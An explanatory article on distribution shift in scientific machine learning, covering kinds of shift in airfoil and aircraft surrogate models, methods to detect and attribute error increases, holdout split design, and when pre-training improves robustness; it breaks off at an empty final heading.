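# Distribution shift in scientific machine learning: which shifts do damage, how to test for them, and when pre-training helps

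## What distribution shift and pre-training mean for a scientific model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people use it on. Machine-learning models now predict how air flows round a wing, what forces act between atoms, whether a tissue slide shows a tumour and what the weather will be next week. Researchers in these fields usually want predictions for cases unlike those already on record, so some shift is normal. It often does little harm, but it can make predictions useless even when they look plausible. One popular remedy is pre-training, which means training a model on a large, broad dataset before training it on the task of interest.

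### A surrogate for a wing

The lift of an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, depends mainly on its shape, its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) and the Reynolds number. The Reynolds number combines speed, size and viscosity, and largely determines whether the flow stays smooth or becomes turbulent. Engineers can compute the lift by solving the equations of fluid motion on a fine grid, but this is slow. A surrogate, a model trained to reproduce the output of a slow simulation, is much quicker. *DD-RNO* (Mehta, Bhati and Akolekar, 2026) describes one that takes about 144 milliseconds per airfoil, roughly 10,000 times faster than a conventional solver.

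A scientific model can perform well under one distribution shift and fail badly under another. In *HiLiftAeroML*, Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026) simulated an airliner with its slats and flaps (movable panels on the front and rear edges of the wing) extended. They ran 180 arrangements of these panels at ten angles of attack each, from 4° to 22°, and trained surrogate models on parts of the data. One surrogate, a network called Transolver, predicted lift with an R² of 0.993 on the benchmark's standard test. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always gives the test set's average, and it has no lower limit. Transolver's R² was 0.987 on high panel deflections missing from the training set, but −18.3 on missing angles of attack.

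Ashton and colleagues warn against comparing scores across these tests, because each has its own set of cases. R² is especially hard to compare, since the same error lowers it more when the true lifts in a test are close together. But the error in surface pressure, which does not have that weakness, went from about 5% to 6% and then to 66%, so the collapse looks real. Both of the harder tests used conditions from outside the training set, but the model failed on only one, so knowing only that a test is unlike the training data is not much use for predicting failure.

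### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the inputs of the surrogate (shape, angle, Reynolds number) and y for the answer (lift). The training data follow a joint probability distribution, which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes how likely each output is for a given input. Either can differ between training and use.

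In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition*. Entrants trained their surrogates on 103 airfoil simulations at Reynolds numbers between 3 and 5 million, and the organisers then tested them on 496 simulations at 2 to 3 million and 5 to 6 million, with the same equations throughout. A model that had learned p(y | x) perfectly for all inputs would lose no accuracy, but real networks do, because the training data constrain them only near the training inputs. *Transolver* (2024), which introduced the network of that name, also gives figures for a much simpler network on airfoils. Its relative error in lift was 0.21 under familiar conditions, 0.41 at unseen angles and 0.62 at unseen Reynolds numbers. Its ranking of the airfoils by lift barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on both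 unseen sets against 0.99 under familiar conditions, so an engineer who only wanted to pick the better of two designs might not notice the shift.

Conditional shift is a change in p(y | x). Ashton and colleagues refined their simulation grid to suit the flow around each aircraft, then compared results for the same aircraft at the same angle. Lift in their validation case hardly changed, but drag changed significantly and came closer to wind-tunnel measurements. A surrogate trained on coarse-grid drag would mispredict refined-grid drag even for shapes in its training set, and more coarse-grid data would not help.

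Output-range shift means that the true answers lie outside the range seen in training. The lift coefficients in the aircraft collection run from about 0.79 to 2.44, so a designer looking for an arrangement that reaches 2.6 needs a model that can predict values higher than any it was trained on. This shift usually occurs with one of the others, since unusual answers tend to come from unusual inputs. It still deserves its own name because some models cannot predict values outside the training range. A standard regression tree, for example, predicts averages of training answers, so its predictions can never exceed the largest one.

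Papers more often use the looser terms in-distribution, for test data drawn in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution, for test data that were not. Each study sets its own rule for what counts as out-of-distribution. *METRO* (2026) defines two such rules for AirfRANS, a public collection of 1,000 airfoil simulations. One reserves the lowest and highest Reynolds numbers for testing, and the other trains on angles from −2.5° to 12.5° and tests up to 2.5° beyond either end. *NeuralFoil* (2025) applies the label to an unfamiliar airfoil shape, on which its largest model agrees almost exactly with XFoil, the program it imitates. This is only one airfoil, chosen as an illustration, but it fits the pattern of the aircraft tests, where a new shape did not necessarily reduce accuracy.

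### What the training data could have contained

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) also divides shifts, independently of these kinds, into in-support and out-of-support. A shift is in-support if every input that could come up in use could also reasonably have come up in training, so that only the frequencies of inputs change. It is out-of-support if some inputs could not reasonably have come up in training. In the paper's example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A test set with those proportions reversed is in-support, because the training set already contained some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A test set of night-time photographs is out-of-support if all the training photographs were taken in the daytime.

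An in-support shift can still do damage if the network has learned a correlation that no longer holds. For example, a network trained mostly on photos of cats in living rooms may have learned to recognise living rooms instead of cats. Similarly, if a wing dataset contained large flap deflections mostly at small angles of attack, the network could learn the effect of the angle as an effect of the flaps. Pre-training deals much better with inputs outside the support of the training data than with biases of this sort.

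The word "reasonably" in the definition calls for judgement. Checking that each input lies within its training range is not enough, because a new combination of familiar values can produce an unfamiliar flow. Ashton and colleagues describe two arrangements of slats and flaps that both have largely attached flow at an 8° angle of attack, meaning that the air follows the surface of the wing. At 18°, the air has separated from much of one wing but remains attached to most of the other. Yagoubi and colleagues similarly note that, for ordinary airfoils, particular pairings of thickness and curvature may produce flow regimes absent from the training data. With many inputs, deciding what is in-support depends on understanding the physics as much as the data.

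### Why a constant law does not give constant answers

It is tempting to think that physics protects a scientific model from conditional shift. The equations of fluid motion do not change between one laboratory and the next, so why should p(y | x)? The trouble is that x rarely contains everything that matters. Let z stand for a relevant variable that nobody recorded. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z | x), summed over the values of z.

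The law of nature (or the simulation code) fixes p(y | x, z), but p(z | x) depends on how people happened to collect the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wing has a drag coefficient of 0.30 on a coarse grid and 0.26 on a refined one, and that the dataset does not record which grid (z) each run used. If 90% of the training runs used the coarse grid, the average drag coefficient for that wing is 0.296. If 90% of later runs use the refined grid, the average falls to 0.264, even though the wing and the equations have not changed.

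The missing variable can also be one that never varied in training. Ashton and colleagues ran every simulation at a Reynolds number of 1.6 million. The full-size aircraft has an average wing chord of about 7 metres, which gives a Reynolds number of about 30 million at the simulated Mach number of 0.2 in sea-level air. A surrogate that takes only shape and angle as inputs would make the same prediction for both cases, although the flow may well differ. Adding the Reynolds number to the inputs would turn this conditional shift into a covariate shift. That wouldn't be enough to correct the predictions, since there would still be no training data at 30 million, but it would show that the full-size case lies outside the training range.

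### Why shift is common in science

This is partly because scientists trying to discover something look for cases outside the existing data. The airfoil problem behind the competition began as a search for shapes with the best ratio of lift to drag, and Yagoubi and colleagues still describe shape optimisation as the ultimate goal. An optimiser that uses a surrogate will leave the region where the surrogate is accurate if the predicted ratio is better elsewhere. A chemist looking for a material stronger than any known one faces the same problem.

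Labels, the correct answers a model trains on, also take a lot of computation to produce. Each aircraft simulation used 300 to 500 million grid cells and typically ran on eight nodes of graphics processors. With so much computation per simulation, large gaps in the dataset's coverage are unavoidable. Eight numbers describe the panel positions, and trying just a low and a high value of each would take 256 arrangements, more than the 180 in the dataset.

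*Solving all laminar flows around airfoils all-at-once* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network without labels by penalising it when its output violates the flow equations. Training took 4.6 days of computing and covered hundreds of millions of combinations of shape, angle and Reynolds number. The resulting surrogate had an average lift error of 4.6%. This is an attractive way to widen the training distribution, but the Reynolds numbers stop at 5,000, where the flow is smooth, while AirfRANS starts at 2 million. An aircraft designer would still be working outside the training range.

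Changes in instruments or simulation settings can also cause distribution shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention tumour-detection models that do worse on slides from a second hospital. In simulations, the settings are easy to lose track of. Most flow simulations rely on a turbulence model, which approximates the eddies too small to compute. Mehta and colleagues report that AirfRANS used the Spalart–Allmaras model, while Yagoubi and colleagues, whose data come from the same collection, name k–ω SST. Presumably one of the descriptions is mistaken. Anyone who extended the dataset with the wrong turbulence model would introduce a conditional shift without knowing it.

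### Ways of training and reusing a model

Suppose a laboratory has pre-trained a network on many simulated flows, and an engineer has 103 airfoil simulations of her own. She could apply the network without further training, which is called zero-shot use. She could also keep the network fixed and train only a small model on the internal representation it computes for each input (its frozen features). This is called linear probing when the small model is a single final layer. Or she could fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on her airfoils. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that fine-tuning the whole network typically performs better than the other two on data like the training data, but this doesn't establish which works best under distribution shift.

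Finally, she could train from scratch, starting from random weights and using only her 103 simulations. She needs this model as a comparison even if she doesn't intend to use it. A from-scratch control uses the same task data and the same network as the pre-trained model. The network must match because its design alone can greatly affect the error. For example, the surrogate of Mehta and colleagues sends points near the wing surface, in the wake and in the outer flow to separate parts of the network. Trained on AirfRANS alone, it had a squared error in streamwise velocity 17 times lower than the strongest competing model, and 23 times lower at unseen Reynolds numbers. If it had also been pre-trained, comparing it with older networks would have made gains from the design look like gains from pre-training.

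A foundation model is pre-trained on broad data and meant for reuse in many tasks. The fullest official assessment of such models for physical science is the National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), which a committee wrote for the US Department of Energy. It defines them as "large-scale neural networks trained on vast amounts of heterogeneous data" that can learn new representations through fine-tuning. The committee has in mind models with trillions of parameters, but scientists often apply the term to far smaller ones, and that broader usage is more practical here.

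Pre-training on many kinds of physics is meant to teach a model something that carries over to new systems. According to the committee, such models can be fine-tuned to physical systems absent from their original training data, often with better results than training from scratch on one narrow domain, and can reduce the computation a simulation needs by up to five orders of magnitude. These gains would be very valuable in scientific machine learning, where each label may take hours of supercomputer time.

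A few pages later in the same chapter, the National Academies committee is less confident. Having listed generalisability among the defining traits of foundation models, it writes that they have yet to demonstrate it across geometries, boundary conditions and transitions such as the onset of turbulence, shock formation or material failure. These are the out-of-support cases for which one would want a pre-trained model. In its chapter on challenges, the committee calls extrapolation across physical regimes with minimal adaptation "largely aspirational" and describes fine-tuning as often expensive and brittle, with performance that degrades under domain shift or a change of grid. The work it cites for that last claim concerns forces between atoms, so the evidence for reactors or fusion plasmas is weaker than the general wording suggests.

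The committee also worries that a model may see too few examples of a rare but critical condition and then report a narrow range of uncertainty around a wrong answer. Traditional simulation codes have established methods for checking the code, comparing it with experiment and estimating its error. The committee concludes that no equivalent methods exist for foundation models. It would therefore use these models for exploratory research, surrogate modelling and advice, but not for control, protection or licensing until such methods exist.

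## How to find and measure the shifts that matter

An engineer who wants to use an existing surrogate on new designs can look for harmful shifts in three steps. She first lists how the training data were produced and how she will use the model. She then measures how far her inputs differ from the training inputs. Finally, she labels some new cases and, if the error has risen, works out why. The first two steps take less work, but only the last can show that a shift has done harm.

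### Listing the differences

The list should cover everything that could affect the answer, including things the dataset does not record. For an airfoil collection, it includes the ranges of shape, angle and Reynolds number, as well as the grid, the turbulence model and the reason someone chose these airfoils over others. Beside each item she writes its value in her own application. A difference in one of the model's inputs points to covariate shift. A difference in anything else points to conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift or Y|X shift. A statistical test of the inputs can't replace this step, because she can't tell from shapes and angles which turbulence model produced the data.

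An unrecorded variable often affects the inputs as well as the answers. For example, a laboratory with a more sensitive instrument may also choose fainter samples. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) analyses this situation, known as hidden confounding, and shows that it can cause covariate shift and conditional shift to occur together. In the paper's demonstration, y increases with x in every setting, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward because the hidden variable has a different average in each setting. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about the hidden one improved predictions for new settings. So if something on the engineer's list differs between training and use, and records of it still exist, it is worth trying as an extra input.

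### Measuring how far the inputs differ

Comparing the range and average of each input catches obvious differences but misses unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. A more thorough method is to train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. The engineer pools equal numbers of old and new inputs, trains the classifier on part of the pool and tests it on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference, while an accuracy near 100% means almost every new case is recognisably new. The inputs the classifier relies on most indicate what has changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, tried this on US census data with a training set restricted to people aged 25 or under, and the most important input was age, as expected.

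This measures the size of a shift, not the harm it does. In the aircraft tests, a classifier given panel positions and angles perfectly separated both the missing deflections and the missing angles from the training data, but only the missing angles ruined the lift predictions. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) also criticizes methods that detect shifts without relating them to performance.

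In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) present a method that aims to detect only harmful shifts, without labels for the new cases. It is designed for tabular foundation models, which are networks pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables. They briefly fine-tune the network's final part to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some familiar, labelled cases. If the new batch is also familiar, these aims conflict, so the error on the labelled cases stays high. If the batch is badly shifted, the aims conflict less, and an unusually low error triggers the alarm. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. The proof behind it covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

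No method that uses only inputs can rule out conditional shift, because p(y | x) can change while p(x) stays the same. With some labels, the engineer can train two classifiers to tell the old data from the new, one using the inputs alone and one using the inputs and labels together. If the labels make the datasets easier to tell apart, p(y | x) has changed. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) develops this idea into a statistic. The statistic detected the deliberate corruption of 10% of the labels in an image collection, but the differences between real groups of annotators were too small for it to pick up.

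### Attributing the rise in error

Suppose the engineer has labelled some new cases and found that the error is higher. Cai and colleagues divide the rise into three parts. Write P for the training distribution and Q for the distribution in use. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error at input x when the answers follow the training relation, and R_Q(x) its average error when they follow the new one. The division also needs a third distribution of inputs, S, which is concentrated on inputs common in both settings. Then, with E for an average over the inputs of the distribution named,

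E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is large if the new setting has more of the inputs on which the model already did badly in training. Reweighting the existing data may then be enough. The middle term measures the harm from conditional shift by comparing the old and new relations on the same inputs. If it is large, the engineer needs to collect new labels or add a missing variable. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. The engineer should then collect examples of those inputs.

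A small example shows why S is useful. Suppose 90% of the training cases are of type A, with error 1, and 10% are of type B, with error 3. In use, the two types are equally common and the errors are 1 for A and 4 for B, so the average error rises from 1.2 to 2.5.

The rise of 1.3 can be split between the mix and the changed relation in two ways. Changing the mix first, while keeping the old errors, gives an average of 2.0, so the mix accounts for 0.8 of the rise and the changed relation for the remaining 0.5. Changing the errors first, while keeping the old mix, gives an average of 1.3, so the changed relation accounts for only 0.1 and the mix for 1.2. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the error on type B rose by 1, and the first calculation applies that increase to half the cases while the second applies it to a tenth.

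Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by comparing the two relations on the shared distribution

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is large only where both p(x) and q(x) are large. Here it gives type A a share of 79% and type B a share of 21%.

| Method | Due to the mix | Due to the changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Change the relation first | 1.20 | 0.10 |
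| Use the shared distribution | 1.09 (0.21 + 0.88) | 0.21 |

The figure of 0.21 still depends partly on how S is chosen. Cai and colleagues mention other reasonable choices, one of which would give 0.17, though they report that the choice made little difference to their conclusions. The stronger reason for using a shared distribution is that one setting may contain inputs that the other lacks. If the engineer's application also included a type C, absent from training, she could not change the mix first, because she would have no data from which to work out the old error on type C.

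The engineer can do this calculation with the classifier from the previous step. Using equal numbers of cases from both settings, she weights each training case by the predicted probability that it came from the new setting, and each new case by the predicted probability that it came from the training setting. Cases that the classifier cannot assign to either setting therefore count the most. She should use training-setting cases that the model was not trained on, or ordinary overfitting will look like damage from shift.

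Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts with known causes. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, without using education as an input. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, and the middle term was large. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia alone raised the Maryland accuracy to 70%. When they trained only on people aged 25 or under, most of the drop in accuracy on the general population was in the last term, and collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, the first term was larger than before, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These are easy cases, built to have one main cause, but in each one the diagnosis suggested a repair that raised accuracy.

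The method can also explain why a remedy fails. One popular remedy trains a network to represent images so that a classifier cannot tell the training images from the new ones. Cai and colleagues found that, on satellite images from later years, this reduced the loss from unfamiliar representations. But the relation between representation and label became less stable, and the network was no more accurate on the new images than an ordinary one.

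The middle term covers only inputs common to both settings, so any error in a new physical regime counts as an input problem, which is a serious weakness for science. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of conditional shift has no definite value when one setting contains inputs that the other lacks. They propose pairing inputs across the two settings, mostly with near neighbours, and comparing the answers within each pair. Their measure can be estimated from data, and they apply it to enzymes, among other things. But it also counts ordinary variation of the answer with the input as conditional shift. For example, if lift changes between Reynolds numbers of 5 and 6 million, pairing the two gives a positive value even though the same equations govern both.

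### Which kind of shift does the most damage

The main evidence for tabular data comes from the WhyShift benchmark in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They compared training and test sets that differed naturally, for example by place or year, and found that conditional shift was the most common kind. In the paper's first version, accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of datasets, and conditional shift caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of those pairs (the introduction says 80%). Algorithms designed to be robust did no better than ordinary training, and the choice of model type mattered more.

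This finding is about shifts that had already done damage, and it is weaker for some kinds of change than for others. In one comparison of 2010 data with 2017 data, conditional shift accounted for only 13% of the loss. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) suggests that tables differ from photographs because tables often lack variables that affect the answer, whereas people label photographs consistently, so mainly the inputs change. By that reasoning, laboratory measurements with poorly recorded conditions are probably prone to conditional shift, like the census data, while simulations with every setting recorded are probably not.

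Hongseok Namkoong worked on both WhyShift and the decomposition, so an independent test would be valuable. The closest to one is *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024), which analysed 680 replications of social-science experiments at 65 sites and tried to predict the result at one site from the data at another. Correcting for differences in recorded characteristics such as age and education was not enough, which agrees with WhyShift. But on a standardised scale, the conditional shift was often smaller than the shift in those characteristics.

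These results are compatible because Jin and colleagues measured the size of each shift, not its effect on a model's error. A model can cope with a large change in the mix of familiar inputs and still fail after a small change in the relation between inputs and outputs. The replicators had also tried to follow the same protocol everywhere. Jin and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold if, for example, one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people.

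*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) measures model error directly. Both a tabular foundation model and XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, were less accurate on datasets with conditional shift than on those with covariate shift. The two groups contain different tasks, though, so some of the gap may be due to harder tasks in the conditional-shift group.

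### Choosing what to hold out

The decomposition needs labels from the new setting, which may not exist before a model is in use. When there are none, researchers imitate the shift by holding back part of the data they already have. How they split the data determines what the test can show. Any split can also suffer from leakage, where near-copies of test items in the training data make the test easier than it looks.

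| Split | Held-out data | Question it answers | Typical leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cases picked at random | How accurate is the model on more data of the same kind? | The same wing at a neighbouring angle |
| Group | Whole groups, such as all cases of one wing or one hospital | Does the model work on a new group? | One group under two names, or two nearly identical groups |
| Time | Everything after a cut-off date | Would a model trained on past data have worked later? | An object that barely changed between measurements before and after the cut-off |
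| Output-range | Cases with the highest or lowest answers | Can the model predict values beyond those in training? | A slight variant of a held-out case that falls just inside the training range |

Leakage can affect almost every case in a random split. In the aircraft collection, neighbouring angles are 2° apart. If a random tenth of the simulations go into the test set, then for a test case in the middle of the angle range, there is about a 99% chance that the training set contains the same arrangement at one or both adjacent angles. The model could score well by interpolating between neighbouring angles and still be useless for a new arrangement.

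The engineer should therefore hold out whatever will be new in her application, such as whole arrangements if she is designing panels or whole angles if she wants to know about steeper flight. Even then, a held-out group may be easy to predict, as some chemical elements are in tests on crystals. A time split comes closest to actual use, but it can only include extremes that have already happened, which is a serious limit for weather models.

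Pre-training makes leakage harder to notice. A large public collection used for pre-training may contain the test cases, even if the researcher removed them from her own training set. The control model, trained from scratch, was not trained on them, so the leak looks like a benefit of pre-training. If the pre-training data has been published, researchers can search it for near-copies of the test cases. Otherwise, the safest test cases are those produced after pre-training.

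### What researchers actually test

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) made group and time splits far more common in machine learning. It collected ten datasets in which the shift came from a real application, such as tumour slides from another hospital or satellite images from later years, whereas earlier tests had often relied on artificial changes to images. Cai and colleagues later reported that special training methods gave no meaningful gain in robustness on the satellite images compared with standard training.

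WILDS mostly covered images, text and molecules, but later benchmarks cover tables. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) says that shift in tables had received little attention despite their wide use. TableShift offers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as healthcare and finance, each with its own shift. According to *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), the team that built TabReD, a later benchmark, argues that all tabular data are tied to a time and that tests should split them by time.

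A ready-made split may still miss the shift that matters. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) argues that splits by convenient labels, such as the source of the data, may not represent real use well, since another division of the same data might be much harder. Averages can also hide a problem in part of a dataset, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether each kind of shift caused a large drop in performance in any subgroup.

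Many applied fields have yet to run such tests. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies of models that predict faults and wear in machines. All the studies built physical knowledge into the model, and a common reason for doing so is to make it work beyond its training data. The review found consistent gains in accuracy over conventional models, but the studies almost never targeted true out-of-distribution generalisation directly. The review covers only physics-informed models, mostly for batteries and bearings, so it does not describe all of prognostics, but these are the models for which one would most expect such evidence.

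### Putting a number on the damage

The simplest measure of damage is the error ratio, a model's error on shifted data divided by its error on unshifted data. The ratio is about 2 at unseen angles and 3 at unseen Reynolds numbers for the lift predictions of the simple airfoil network described earlier. It is about 13 for the aircraft surrogate's surface-pressure predictions at missing angles.

The ratio of shifted to unshifted error is a poor way to choose between models. Suppose one model has an error of 0.10 on unshifted data and 0.30 on shifted data, while another has errors of 0.20 and 0.40. The first is more accurate on both sets, so anyone who needs predictions should choose it, but the second looks more robust because its ratio is 2 and the first model's is 3. The error rises by 0.20 for both models, and the first has the worse ratio only because it started from a smaller error. Papers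 should always report both errors along with the ratio.

The ratio can also be high because the shifted cases are harder for any model, for instance because their measurements are noisier. Training a reference model on data from the new setting helps to separate the two explanations. If that model does just as badly on the new cases, the shift is probably not the cause.

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too, and *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the same holds for nine tabular foundation models. A pre-trained model may therefore do better on shifted data only because it is better in general. To account for this, some researchers measure effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its performance on unshifted data predicts.

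The from-scratch control shows what pre-training contributed, but the comparison is fair only if both models are tuned equally carefully. A network that starts from random weights may need a different learning rate and many more training steps, so reusing the fine-tuning settings could put it at a disadvantage. Several runs with different random starts are worthwhile when the task dataset is small, because chance can then noticeably affect the results. Both models should be tested on shifted and unshifted data, since pre-training could help on one and not the other.

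The sample-efficiency gain is how many times as much task data the from-scratch control needs to match the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model reaches an error of 0.10 with 100 simulations and the control needs 400, the gain is 4. If the control doesn't reach 0.10 even with all the available data, one can only give a lower bound on the gain.

A small difference in error can correspond to a large gain, depending on how quickly more data helps. Suppose the control's error falls in proportion to n^(−b), where n is the number of training cases. If both models train on the same number of cases, then

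gain = (control's error / fine-tuned model's error)^(1/b)

A fine-tuned model with 10% lower error has a gain of about 1.2 if b = 0.5, but about 2.9 if b = 0.1, where extra data helps very little. The gain can also change with the amount of task data, so a single value is hard to interpret without the dataset size and test set.

The gain doesn't account for the compute used in pre-training. If pre-training took 50,000 simulations, each needing as much compute as a simulation for the task, and each new task then needed 100 simulations instead of 400, it would take about 167 tasks to make up for the simulations used in pre-training. A shared public model may easily be used for that many tasks, but a single group with one airfoil problem would do better to run the extra 300 simulations.

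## Why pre-training can help with new inputs but not with biased data

Pre-training gives a network different starting weights, so it can improve the final model only if some effect of those weights survives fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out exactly what survives in logistic regression, a simple model, and then tested on images whether deep networks behave similarly. Their rule of thumb is that pre-training can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in those data.

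### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. It then estimates the probability of the positive label as 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Training starts from weights w_init, which are either random or taken from pre-training, and gradient descent adjusts them in small steps to fit the task data.

The theorem applies when the task data lack variation in some direction, as when every wing in a dataset is free of ice. Let W be the space spanned by the task inputs, meaning everything one can build by scaling them and adding them together. Gradient descent then ends at

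ŵ = w_task + proj⊥(w_init)

The term w_task is the point in W that best fits the task data, and it depends only on those data. The term proj⊥(w_init) is the part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to every task input.

The proof rests on the form of the gradient. Each training step changes the weights by a weighted sum of the task inputs, so no step can alter the part at right angles to them. That part also has no effect on the scores of the task inputs, so it cannot influence the rest of the training. Within W, the error has a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches it from any start. (The theorem assumes that a lowest point exists. If a boundary could separate the labels perfectly, the weights would keep growing for ever.)

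In an invented example, an engineer wants to predict whether the air stays attached to a wing. The input x₁ is 1 for every wing of her design, and x₂ measures the ice on it. She has tested four clean wings, so their inputs are all (1, 0). The air stayed attached on three and separated on one, perhaps because of something she didn't record. The error is lowest when the predicted probability is 3/4, which makes the weight on x₁ equal to ln 3, or about 1.10. Training never changes the weight on x₂, because x₂ was always 0.

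Now she asks the model about an iced wing, (1, 2). If the weight on x₂ started at 0, the score is 1.10 and the model predicts attached flow with 75% probability. If pre-training on other wings had set that weight to −1, the score is 1.10 − 2 = −0.90 and the probability of attached flow is 29%. She can't tell from her own data which answer is better. The pre-trained model is right if ice affects her wings as it affected the others, and may be badly wrong if it doesn't.

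For a clean wing, both models predict a 75% chance that the air stays attached. If she had happened to test unusually good wings, and the air stayed attached on only half of the clean wings in service, both models would be equally overconfident, however much data went into pre-training.

In the theorem, an input is new only if it has a component in a direction that the task data do not cover. The input (5, 0) is far outside the training range, but it lies in a covered direction, so both models give it the same score. Similarly, pre-training could not help a linear model predict at a Reynolds number higher than any in training, provided that the Reynolds number had varied at all. A deep network is not linear, and its starting weights may well affect its predictions at such inputs, so the theorem suggests a rule for deep networks but cannot establish one.

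### Separating robustness from general accuracy

To measure effective robustness, which discounts a pre-trained model's general advantage in accuracy, researchers need a baseline of models trained from scratch. For many shifts, if one plots the shifted accuracy of these models against their unshifted accuracy, the points fall close to a line. The line is straighter after applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, to both accuracies. With a and b for the slope and intercept of that line,

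effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(a Φ⁻¹(unshifted accuracy) + b)

For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy on unshifted data should get about 69% on shifted data. Its effective robustness is 6 percentage points if it gets 75%, and zero if it gets 69%, even if it is more accurate than every other model. The measure makes sense only where the from-scratch models lie close to a line, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose shifts where they do.

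### The image experiments

The experiments mostly used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the line to 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch, then compared it with 55 models that other researchers had pre-trained on various datasets and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches of the same kinds of objects. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs closely resembling the original, none had more than 1.8 percentage points. The largest model had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images, so the small gains on ImageNet-V2 are probably not due to a lack of scale.

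To find the cause, they altered ImageNet in four ways:

| Training images | Test images | Type of shift | Effective robustness of pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tints | In-support | Near zero |
| Half of the classes are common and half rare | Frequencies reversed | In-support | Near zero |
| No tints | Random tints | Out-of-support | Substantial |
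| Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The two tint experiments make the best comparison because their test images are tinted in the same way. Pre-training helped when the tints were new, but not when the network had learned from the training data to use them to predict the class.

The one exception was when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. In that case, pre-training did provide some robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with random tints were so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that the pre-trained models learned more from the few available. This is plausible, but it means there is no sharp boundary between a strong bias and a gap in coverage.

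They also divided real shifted datasets into familiar-looking and unfamiliar-looking images, using a classifier like the one described in the previous section. On sketches, and on a collection of paintings, sculptures and cartoons, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar-looking images. This difference remained after they reweighted the images to make both parts equally difficult. Only 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 artworks were classified as familiar-looking, so the estimates for those parts are less certain. On ImageNet-V2, pre-training gave little robustness on either part, although the classifier labelled 8,080 of the 10,000 images unfamiliar-looking. Those photographs may just be harder than the originals, in which case pre-training had no failure of extrapolation to correct.

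### Correcting the bias separately

If pre-training and bias correction deal with different failures, using both should help more than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, where a model has to work in later years and in regions with little training data. To correct for bias, they retrained only the last layer, on data weighted so that every region counted equally. Pre-training and the correction each gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave more. The two methods also corrected errors on largely different images.

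Another experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train models to recognise blond hair. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can do well on average by using gender as a clue and still fail on blond men. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on the whole collection gave very little effective robustness. The researchers then built a set of just 64 images of women, in which each photograph appeared once unedited and once with the hair colour changed, so that only the hair distinguished the two classes. Fine-tuning the same model on this set gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the set contained no men.

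Training from scratch on the edited images also gave robust models, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images. So the small dataset removed the bias, and pre-training made up for its lack of variety. However, the researchers chose the learning rate by averaging results over many such datasets, drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, so someone with only 64 images could not tune the model as well.

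### When pre-training gives the wrong answer

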